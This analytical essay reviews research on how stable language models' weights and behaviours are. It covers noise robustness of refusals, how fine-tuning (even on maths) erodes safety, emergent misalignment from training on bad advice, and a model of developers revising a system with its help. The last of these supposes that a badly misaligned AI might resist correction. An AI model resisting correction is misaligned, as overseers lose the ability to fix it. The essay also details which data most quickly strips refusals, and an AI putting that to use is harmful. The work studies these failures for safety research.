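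The noise scale of 0.01 is more doubtful than the confidence level. The appendix gives the tested range as 0 to 0.003, and the programming score above is zero by 0.006. Chen and colleagues use a scale of 0.003 when they derive a guarantee from this experiment, and they put the average safety score at that scale at 90% or more. The claim is better supported at 0.003.

### Random and worst-case directions

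Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction, keeping the displacement the same length as the random ones. Every ability of all three models collapsed at the smallest step the researchers tested in that direction.

Both findings can hold at once because a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion weights, so noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of

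0.003 · √(7·10⁹) ≈ 251

but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only 0.003. Suppose refusals fail when the weights move more than 0.01 along one direction u, and that no other direction matters. The stable-behaviour region is then a slab, 0.02 thick and unlimited in every other direction. About 99.9% of random displacements of length 251 stay inside the slab, while a displacement just over 0.01 long leaves it if it points along u.

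The region could be very thin in many directions even if over 90% of the random directions tested leave the score unchanged. For example, with a hundred harmful directions at right angles to each other, each with the same limit of 0.01, about 92% of random displacements would still do no harm.

Chen and colleagues measured scores along straight lines in weight space, each running from Qwen2.5-7B through a different fine-tuned version of it. These fine-tuning directions are neither random nor chosen as the worst case.

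| Fine-tuning data | Scores along the line |
|---|---|
| similar to the original training data | about as stable as in random directions |
| general instructions from another source | a narrower region with steeper edges |
| harmful examples | safety collapses quickly, other abilities remain |

Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws can start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a similar comparison for training on code, the region for refusals was much narrower along the gradient direction for insecure code than along the direction for secure code, while the MMLU region was about equally wide along both. A model can therefore leave the region for one behaviour while staying inside the region for another.

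How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights does not determine whether they have left a region. Chen and colleagues conclude that all common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the region because the distances they list are below 251, but 251 is the length of random noise that the model tolerates. One run on harmful examples moved the weights by only 0.071, about a 3,500th of that length, and safety collapsed quickly along the line for harmful data. Even by the 251 limit, the conclusion is wrong for one listed model, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, whose distance was 359.

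### From the size of the region to a guarantee

Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that fine-tuning can do, even in the worst direction. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before it answers. Write S̄(θ) for the average score over this noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, a distance r, then

S̄(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise spreads the original weights into one cloud and the fine-tuned weights into another. If r is a tenth of σ, the clouds overlap almost completely. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can then differ by at most 0.04 between them, however abruptly the score itself changes.

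The guarantee fades quickly with distance. With σ = 0.003 and an average safety score of 90% before fine-tuning, it promises

- 61% at a distance of 0.003
- 50% at a distance of about 0.004
- 2% at a distance of 0.01.

These distances are tiny compared with the noise's length of 251, because the guarantee has to cover the direction in which the region is thinnest. The formula is exact for a move straight towards a single flat boundary, so no stronger guarantee is possible from the average score and the distance alone.

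Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues list, at a distance of 0.071, is far beyond this range. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it usually does little harm because it doesn't move the weights in the most harmful directions. Their evidence for this is experimental, since the theorem gives no useful limit at such distances.

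The guarantee also covers only the average over many noisy copies of the model. Chen and colleagues extend it to a single noisy copy, but their theorem requires the score to change at a limited rate as the weights move. A score that counts right and wrong answers does not meet this condition because it changes in jumps.

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to altered prompts. A change to the input can have the same effect on the first layer's output as a change to that layer's weights, so tolerance of one suggests some tolerance of the other. They call this analysis heuristic. It covers replacing a token with a nearly identical one, such as the same word with a leading space, but not attacks that split a prompt into entirely different tokens.

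A larger region would give a stronger guarantee, so Chen and colleagues tried to widen it by adding noise to the weights at every step of pre-training. They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. When evaluated without noise, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss than an ordinarily trained one (3.11 against 3.05). With noise at a level of 0.035 added to the weights, its loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model. The noise-trained model also lost less of its original ability after fine-tuning on four other data sets.

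Their own figures contradict their conclusion that damage from random noise is an upper bound on damage from benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on web text raised its loss on the original data to 8.53, more than the strongest noise did, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Training with noise did reduce forgetting in these small models, but tolerance of noise did not reliably predict less forgetting. A model trained with mild dropout, which disturbs activations at random, reached a loss of only 4.97 under the strongest noise but 10.42 after the same fine-tuning.

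### Does this region deserve the name "basin"?

Part of the flat floor comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 tokens, and at each position the right token leads its only rival by 6 units of log-odds. Noise shifts each lead independently with standard deviation s, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

| s | Each token right | Whole answer right |
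|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.87% | 87% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 10% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 0.1% |

The score for whole answers falls steeply to a floor, although the probabilities change gradually. At s = 1.5 the score is still almost perfect, but the average loss per token has already tripled, from 0.0025 to 0.0074.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B. When they measured the likelihood the model gave to correct text, the landscape was smooth and had no floor. They attribute the gradual decline in abilities that Peng and colleagues saw to the use of likelihood-based scores.

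They argue, however, that the floor is more than an effect of thresholds. Inside the region, the altered models often phrased their answers differently but still got the final answer right. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these differences. In one example, several noisy copies refused the same request for help with hacking, each in different words. This counts against explanations like the simple model above, in which a single changed token makes the answer wrong. But the scorer gives many different texts the same score, so the floor reflects both real tolerance in the model and a scoring rule that ignores small changes.

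The experiment gives no evidence of an attractor, because it ends once the researchers have scored the altered model, with no further training that could move the weights back. In the two-weight network, if noise moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), the output becomes 1.21, which still rounds to 1. Further training with the answer 1 returns the output to 1, while training with the answer 2 moves it past 1.5 and takes the weights out of the stable-behaviour region. The region is the same in both cases because its definition doesn't involve training.

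Small changes to a model's trained weights can also strengthen its refusals. Without a system prompt, an older Vicuna model refused more harmful requests at slightly altered weights than at its original ones. Peng and colleagues also found that adding a little noise to Llama 2's weights made some of the prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat its refusals fail. They note that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on several noisy copies of a model at once.

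### Changing a few chosen weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT had OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra read and edit the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in a Python session, without using gradients. Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights (0.016%), and the small model's score on the maths test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The team published the result in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Syed (2026) reproduced and analysed the experiment in *A Bias in Disguise*. In Syed's run, the edited model finished and correctly solved 52.1% of the problems.

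The edit made the small model less likely to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of space. The share of its answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. In Syed's tests, the unedited model already scored 41% when he turned off its long reasoning, so much of the gain came from finishing answers it could already work out. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, the MIT team found no significant gain in maths when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck repeating itself.

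Astra edited 64 columns in each of two weight matrices, in layers 15 and 19. Writing W for the original columns and u for a vector of length 1, the new columns are

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

This multiplies the component of the columns' output along u by 1 − 6 = −5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Syed found that the signal along u was 40% to 56% stronger when the model was looping than when it finished its answer.

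To find out how special this choice of weights was, Syed trained small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers. He chose either the weights with the largest gradients or weights at random positions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, where the unedited model scored 15.4%, the results were:

| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | – |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
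| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The positions of the changed weights were random, but training still chose their new values. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, the positions hardly mattered. Although 0.016% is a small share of the model, it includes far more adjustable numbers than this repair needs.

Syed also explains how so few weights can have such a large effect. Some of the model's internal signals have nearly the same value at every token, so changing the weights that multiply them adds nearly the same vector at every token. This has the effect of a bias term, which the model's linear layers lack. He tested the explanation on an edit confined to four such signals by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the edited model 42.7%, and the model with the added vectors 45.8%.

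The response to these edits also had a threshold, much as noise has little effect on a score until it reaches a certain level. Syed split his edit of 1,398 weights into two parts. With either part alone, most of the looping remained, and the model finished its reasoning on only about 60 to 65 of 500 problems. With both parts, it finished on 342.

Astra's edit removed one behaviour but changed others much less. With long reasoning turned off, the edited model scored 37% on MATH-500 and 57% on GSM8K, compared with 41% and 56% before the edit. Both differences could be due to chance.

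It is less clear how generally language models can make such edits. *WeightBench*, by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), covers 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights, and finds that leading models cannot yet repair language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a successful edit by trial and error without understanding the network. Astra ran the small model 50 times while working on the edit, so some trial and error was possible. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra's ability probably comes from training on accounts of similar experiments by humans.

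The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of an edit. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes three edits to the same matrix in Qwen3.5-0.8B, all meant to improve its maths. One changed 1,023 values, another about a million and the third nearly two million. Larger models may also need larger edits. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), successful edits were larger when the edited model had 7 billion weights, and only the large ones damaged it.

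All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. The tests of random noise covered chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and the search for the worst direction covered three models with 7 or 8 billion. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would tolerate more random noise, but not that they would tolerate more change in the worst direction, where even the smallest step destroyed every ability the researchers measured.

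## Whether further training pulls a model back or carries it away

The noise experiments involved no further training, so they could not show whether further training returns a model to its earlier behaviour after a disturbance. That depends on the training data. Continued safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so its gradient pushes the model back towards refusing. Fine-tuning on maths problems includes no harmful requests, so its loss may hardly change when the model stops refusing them. If so, the fine-tuning won't restore the refusals, just as the two-weight network stays where a perturbation along its curve of minima puts it.

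A developer who fine-tunes a safe model on maths therefore cannot expect the training to repair damage, though a simple geometric argument suggests that it should not cause any.

### Why an unrelated task should be harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out this argument before rejecting it. They score an aligned behaviour, such as refusing, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and they assume that the original model already answers ideally. The drop in this score after fine-tuning then equals the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on those prompts. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

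damage ≈ ½·ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the output probabilities. Eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the behaviour is sensitive.

An update of length η in a random direction causes expected damage of η²·Tr(F)/(2n) in a model with n weights. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, and the behaviour is equally sensitive to 1,000 directions and insensitive to all others. A random update then causes, on average, one three-millionth of the damage of an equally long update within the sensitive directions.

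Real fine-tuning is much more harmful than this. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. One reason is that fine-tuning updates follow the gradient of a particular task rather than random directions. Springer and colleagues argue that even if that gradient starts at right angles to every sensitive direction, the path can bend towards them.

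### How the path bends

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H its Hessian there. The alignment instability condition of Springer and colleagues has three parts:

- F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and all its other eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
- The component of g in those d sensitive directions is at most ε.
- The vector Hg has a substantial component in the sensitive directions. Formally, ‖F^½·P·Hg‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto those directions.

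The vector Hg matters because it describes how the path of gradient flow curves. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

where θ* is the starting point. The first term hardly enters the sensitive directions, but the second moves into them in proportion to t². Since damage grows with the square of this movement, it grows with t⁴.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the fine-tuning loss be L = x + c·x·y and the damage to alignment ½λy². At the origin the slope is 1 along x and 0 along y, so training moves only x at first. Once x has moved, however, the loss also slopes along y:

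dx/dt = −(1 + c·y), dy/dt = −c·x

Early in training x ≈ −t, so y ≈ ½ct² and

damage ≈ λc²t⁴/8

With c = 0.01 and λ = 8, the damage grows from 0.0001 at time 1 to about 1 at time 10, a ten-thousandfold increase for ten times as much training.

Nothing in this loss pulls y back to zero, but safety examples in the fine-tuning data would. If they add a tenth of the alignment damage to the loss, y decays at a rate of 0.8 while the task pushes it up, and the damage at time 10 is only about 0.05. The damage still grows, now in proportion to t², because x keeps moving.

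### A gap in the quartic law

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold. Their proof does not fully support this. The quadratic formula for damage has an error of up to the third power of the distance moved, and gradient flow moves the weights a distance proportional to t. The proof therefore gives a damage of at least γ²t⁴/8 minus an error of order t³, and for small t the error can be the larger of the two. (Their main text also multiplies γ² by λ, although γ as they define it already contains this factor. In the example γ = c√λ, so γ²t⁴/8 is the whole damage.)

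The error can cancel the quartic growth. If the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the behaviour depends only on y − ½c·x², the damage is ½λ(y − ½c·x²)². At the origin, F, g and H are the same as before, so all three conditions hold with the same constants. But the harmless settings now form a parabola, and the training path curves with it. The damage grows with the eighth power of time and reaches only about 0.000006 at time 10.

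In this second example, a common type of defence that removes the part of each update lying in the original sensitive directions would backfire. It would hold y at zero while x moves away, and the damage at time 10 would be about 1. Springer and colleagues argue that such defences have to track the sensitive directions as they rotate. An appendix to their paper extends the quartic law to rotating directions, but only if the coupling outweighs the rotation, a requirement that is not among the three conditions.

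Even where the law holds, it describes only the beginning of training, because the expansion in powers of t fails as the weights move farther from their starting point. The law also assumes gradient flow, which leaves out mini-batches, momentum and Adam.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on the chat models Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. They found a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep decline, which fits the requirement that only a few directions are sensitive. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample guarantees part of this decline.

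They then fine-tuned both models on seven data sets, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
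| dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Harmless data can clearly weaken refusals. Training on a hundred maths problems raised Qwen3's harmfulness rating most of the way to the level it reached after training on openly harmful answers. But Springer and colleagues also write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, when two LoRA runs on LLaMA lowered the rating from 1.11 to 1.10.

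To connect these ratings with the geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score by applying the quadratic damage formula to the compressed weight changes. When all weights were trained, the score was higher for the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice than for the harmless data. The instructions chosen to weaken safety raised LLaMA's rating to 3.70, but their overlap score was not clearly higher than that of the harmless data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original F a poor guide.

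They describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance. It can indicate a risk of damage before anyone tests the model's answers, but it is calculated from the weight changes, so one has to fine-tune the model first.

The score also doesn't show how the weights entered the sensitive directions. A direct push from the first step and a gradual bend can end at the same point. Distinguishing them requires measuring the coupling, which Springer and colleagues did not do because they consider second-order calculations to require too much computation. The condition needs only the product Hg, not the full Hessian, which is infeasible to compute for a billion-weight model. Edge Flow makes this kind of calculation at every step, so measuring γ may be practical for models of this size.

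The growth law could also be tested by measuring the KL divergence on safety prompts early in training. Doubling the training time should multiply the divergence by 16 if the path bends into the sensitive directions, but only by 4 if the gradient points into them from the start. The experiments report ratings after training and do not fit a growth curve. Other studies found a sudden loss of refusals, but this cannot replace such a fit, because the suddenness may come from scoring whole answers, as in the noise experiments.

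### Whether safety has directions of its own

Experiments in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) make the direct push more plausible. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues compared five Llama and Qwen models, each with 1 to 7 billion weights, before and after alignment training, and extracted the main directions in which the weights differed. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along these directions.

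Harmful updates and maths updates had about the same share of their squared length in the alignment directions, no more than in random directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should be concentrated there and maths updates should not. But movement along the alignment directions affected behaviour more than equally large movement along random directions, whichever data produced it. It improved maths more and also increased harmfulness more.

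Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions retained about a third of the gain in maths and about two fifths of the increase in harmfulness. Removing the alignment directions from the update gave no selective protection, because harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while maths ability fell faster.

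They then asked whether safety could occupy some other set of directions. Such directions should appear in both alignment updates and harmful updates, since both change safety, though in opposite ways. But in the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the maths updates and the harmful ones. In models they had trained specifically on safe answers, it was between the maths and safety updates. The same pattern held in individual layers and in a model trained for safety with a different method, direct preference optimisation.

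Ponkshe and colleagues' results do not refute the first part of the instability condition, which requires refusals to be sensitive to only a few directions. Those directions may also matter for maths, and Ponkshe and colleagues derived theirs from weight differences, whereas Springer and colleagues used the Fisher matrix. The results do raise doubt about the second part, which requires the fine-tuning gradient to start almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. The gradient may not start that way if learning maths relies on the same directions as refusing.

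Even a small direct component would matter. In the first example above, the bend moves y by 0.5 in the first 10 units of time. A gradient that pushed y at a constant rate of 0.05, a twentieth of the rate at which x moves, would move it just as far in that time. Fine-tuning could then damage alignment without any contribution from curvature, and the damage would at first grow with the square of time.

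### When the broadly misaligned solution is the more stable one

When a model is trained on openly bad advice, several changes to the model can fit the same data. A model that learns to give bad medical advice could do so only when the question is medical, or it could become harmful in general. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment, and the earlier example of training on insecure code is a case of it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

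In the team's early experiments, training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave such advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not solve the problem. Models still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When a twelfth was bad, their general answers were fine, but they gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

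To obtain a narrow model, the team added the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on questions from other fields to the loss, which penalised any change in behaviour there. With a strong enough penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, but training without the penalty doesn't reach it.

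The team then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways, for changes of three sizes. The smallest was a single vector added to the activations of one layer, and the other two were LoRA matrices of rank 1 and rank 32 in the same layer.

They first rescaled each learned change to different lengths and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change. Next, they replaced part of each change with noise at right angles to it. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. Finally, they removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training on the same medical advice, and the models became broadly misaligned.

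The last test comes closest to applying the definition of an attractor. If a line of equal loss joined the narrow and broad solutions, as it did for the classifiers of shapes and backgrounds, a narrow model would stay narrow after the penalty was removed. The model did not stay narrow, so the loss must slope down from the narrow solution to the broad one, which is consistent with the broad solution's lower loss in the first test.

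It is less clear why the broad solution has the lower loss. One hypothesis from the team is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and its rare mistakes add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99, while the narrow model does so on 98% of the questions but gives it 0.05 on the other 2%. The average loss is then 0.01 for the broad model and 0.07 for the narrow one. The team has not confirmed that this happens in the trained models.

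Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for better solutions. They found no run that learned the narrow task well and was better aligned outside it at a similar or lower training loss. Such a search can miss solutions, but the result is consistent with the view that training favors the broadly misaligned solution.

This stability holds for training on bad medical advice, but broad misalignment may not survive other training. When the team added the penalty to models that were already broadly misaligned, continued training eventually made them narrowly misaligned. Each loss has its own attractor, so neither result shows a permanent property of the model.

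### A difference in length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust emergent misalignment and its reversal are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, alternating between the risky answers and the safe ones. At intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers were coherent but misaligned.

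Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Training on safe advice then seemed to realign it after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the cycle with safe answers of similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The original result is therefore weaker evidence that the aligned state is an attractor than it first appeared.

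Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier reported result, that the direction of the LoRA weights turns sharply when misalignment appears. They saw one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had many smaller turns.

Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overestimate how robust emergent misalignment is. Their results most weaken the claims about quick and lasting realignment. They did reproduce the misalignment, and they studied only one model, mainly on one data set. The comparison between narrow and broad solutions is less affected by the problem of length, because Soligo and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same medical answers.

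Whether training has carried a model away from alignment can also depend on the model and on the questions used to test it. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and concluded that emergent misalignment mainly changes the answers to harmless questions. Springer and colleagues, however, found that the same types of bad advice made other models much more willing to answer harmful requests.

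### Faster the second time

A model can return to its old score without returning to its old state. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the share of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its value before the safety training. They then trained the models on the safe answers again. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models became safe in the second.

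Models that had learned harmful advice and then unlearned it also became misaligned again faster, in only a few steps. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught models to write positive or negative film reviews. They also found that, after the reversal, models with the same score assigned different probabilities to the first-stage answers, depending on how long the first stage had lasted.

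Their theory explains how equal scores can hide such a difference. Let S be the share of safe answers, s(i) the probability of wording i among the model's safe answers, u(i) the same for its unsafe answers, and q(i) the probability of wording i in the training data. In the simplest case, where training on one wording does not affect the scores of other wordings,

dS/dt ∝ S(1 − S)·[ Σ(s − u)·q + (1 − S)·Σu² − S·Σs² ]

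Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force and the other two terms together the rebound force.

Two hypothetical models both answer safely half the time. The first spreads its safe answers evenly over ten wordings, while the second, because of earlier training, uses one of those wordings for 90% of its safe answers. Both spread their unsafe answers evenly over ten other wordings. If the new training data always uses the second model's most common safe wording, the expression in brackets is 0.1 for the first model and 0.54 for the second. The second model's share of safe answers therefore rises more than five times as fast at the start, although counting safe answers before training would not reveal this difference.

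The rebound force is weaker when the safe answers are more varied. At S = 0.9, with unsafe answers again spread over ten wordings, it is −0.89 if the model has a single safe wording and −0.08 if it has ten equally likely ones. This suggests that safety training with varied answers should last longer. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. At equal levels of safety, the models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

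The rebound force depends only on the model's current probabilities, so despite its name it does not pull the model towards its original state. If safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, the force is zero at S = ½, however the model behaved before safety training.

Huang and colleagues did not measure either force in a language model, and they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory. The theory assumes that training on one example affects the model's outputs for other examples in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models with 2 to 8 billion weights and little or no earlier safety training.

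The length of the answers could also have affected these results. The safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from an existing data set, so the two probably differed in style. The models may have relearned the style of the safe answers faster, and with it the safe content. In the experiments with film reviews, both kinds of text came from the same source, which makes it less likely that style explains the whole effect.

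### When developers keep revising a system

In the work discussed so far, researchers chose the training data and gradient steps moved the weights. Paul Christiano's basin of corrigibility concerns a larger process, in which developers repeatedly revise a system with its help. There are two opposing views of where this process leads.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment theory, argues that a nearly aligned system will correct its remaining errors. His argument assumes that the system can recognise an error in its own goals, wants to remove it, and can influence the next version through its proposals. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expect drift when developers select new versions with fixed, unreliable metrics. Their prediction assumes that the metrics miss some errors and that each round of selection favours the same errors.

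The two views can both be right about parts of one process. Let x be the size of an error that the developers' tests miss, and suppose that each revision changes it to

x → r·x + b

Here r is the fraction of existing error that remains after the system corrects itself, and b is the new error that selection adds. With r = 0.9 and b = 0, the error shrinks by a tenth per revision. With r = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the error approaches b/(1 − r) = 1, so the process has an attractor away from perfect alignment. Without self-correction (r = 1) and with the same b, the error grows by 0.1 per revision without limit.

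Self-correction may also fail once the error is large, because a badly misaligned system might resist correction. Suppose that r is 0.9 while x is below 0.8 and 1.1 above it. If selection added no error (b = 0), every start below 0.8 would return to zero, as Dearnaley's view suggests. With b = 0.1, a perfectly aligned system passes 0.8 at the sixteenth revision, after which its error grows faster and faster. With b = 0.05, it settles at 0.5. Whether the basin protects the system therefore depends on how much error selection adds as well as on the system's goals.

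Using the same metrics each time also matters. If developers used a new test each time, with independent errors of typical size 0.1 in either direction, many of the errors would cancel. With r = 0.9, the typical accumulated error would level off at about 0.23 instead of 1.

Researchers could measure both numbers in small models by planting errors of several known sizes, letting the model help revise itself for many rounds, and selecting each version with a fixed set of tests. They would track the planted errors with separate tests that aren't used for selection. If errors below some size shrink whatever tests the developers use, that supports Dearnaley. If they grow in the direction that the selection tests miss, and grow less when those tests change from round to round, that supports Redwood Research's view. A control group revised without the model's help would show how much of any correction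 comes from the developers.

None of the fine-tuning experiments above provides this evidence, because the models had no influence on their own training. Huang and colleagues do provide a concrete example of an unreliable metric, the share of safe answers. Developers who select versions by this metric would treat two models with equal scores as interchangeable, even if one needed only a few steps of training to become misaligned again.

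## What stability can and cannot show about safe and truthful outputs

A developer may hope that a stable model needs less testing. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. Training has brought the weights to a stable attractor.
2. The loss there is low, so the model behaves well on its training data.
3. This good behaviour carries over to new inputs.
4. The model's outputs will therefore be safe, or true.

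Each of the first three claims needs its own evidence.

### Stable weights and the next answer

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so any setting of them is trivially a fixed point, whether training converged or stopped halfway. The next answer depends on the current weights, the prompt and any random sampling. Stability, as the earlier sections use the term, describes what happens if someone trains the model further or disturbs its weights, so it is relevant to later versions of the model rather than to the current version's answers.

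Training may also end while the weights are still drifting towards infinity or bouncing at the edge of stability. Whether the weights have converged does not by itself determine whether the outputs are good. Suppose we train the two-weight network on a false label, with −1 instead of 1 as the answer for the input 1. The loss becomes ½(w1·w2 + 1)². Flipping the sign of w2 turns this landscape into the original one, so both have the same sharpness, barriers and learning coefficients at matching points, and a network that has learned the false answer is exactly as stable as one that has learned the true answer.

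### What a low loss rewards

Suppose that 70% of the training texts that answer some question give the same false answer, and 30% give the true one. If a model gives the false answer with probability q, its average cross-entropy loss on these texts is

L(q) = −0.7·ln q − 0.3·ln(1 − q)

| Probability of the false answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 3.23 |

The loss is lowest when the model repeats the falsehood 70% of the time. A model that tells the truth 99% of the time has more than five times that loss. If the lowest-loss model always picks its most probable answer, it repeats the falsehood every time.

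Further training on the same texts also undoes corrections. Let z be the log-odds of the false answer, and treat z as the only weight. Gradient flow then gives

dz/dt = 0.7 − q

A model that starts at q = 1% is again giving the false answer half the time after about 9 units of time, and the rate keeps rising towards 70%. This training process has an attractor, but moving towards it makes a truthful model less truthful.

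Real texts contain cues about their source, which can lower the loss further. Suppose three quarters of the texts come from forums, where 90% of the answers are false, and one quarter from encyclopaedias, where 10% are. The overall share of false answers is still 70%. A model that uses the cue reaches a loss of 0.33. With the same weights, it repeats the falsehood 90% of the time when the prompt resembles a forum and 10% of the time when it resembles an encyclopaedia.

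It also matters whether the false texts agree. If 30% of the texts give the true answer and the other 70% split evenly between seven different falsehoods, each falsehood has a share of only 10%, and the true answer is the most probable. A model can therefore pick the right answer without any preference for truth.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested for such a preference while allowing for this effect. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only copies frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share.

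With 86 million weights, the correct share was 59% when the errors were random, but only 49% when they all followed one consistent false rule. When the false rule was more common than the truth, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the texts were false, and in 90% when 80% were. The contrast between random and consistent errors also appeared in models with up to 3 billion weights.

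An earlier version of the paper attributed the preference to irregular errors being harder to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the evidence for this explanation after control experiments failed to support it. The models did show some preference for the truth over one consistent false rule of a different kind, so consistency alone does not determine the result. The data were synthetic and the models small, but the results fit the calculation above, in which frequency and agreement between texts determine which outputs achieve a low loss.

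### Falsehoods from error-free data

In these examples, the falsehoods come from the training texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can produce falsehoods even if every training text is true. Its theory concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

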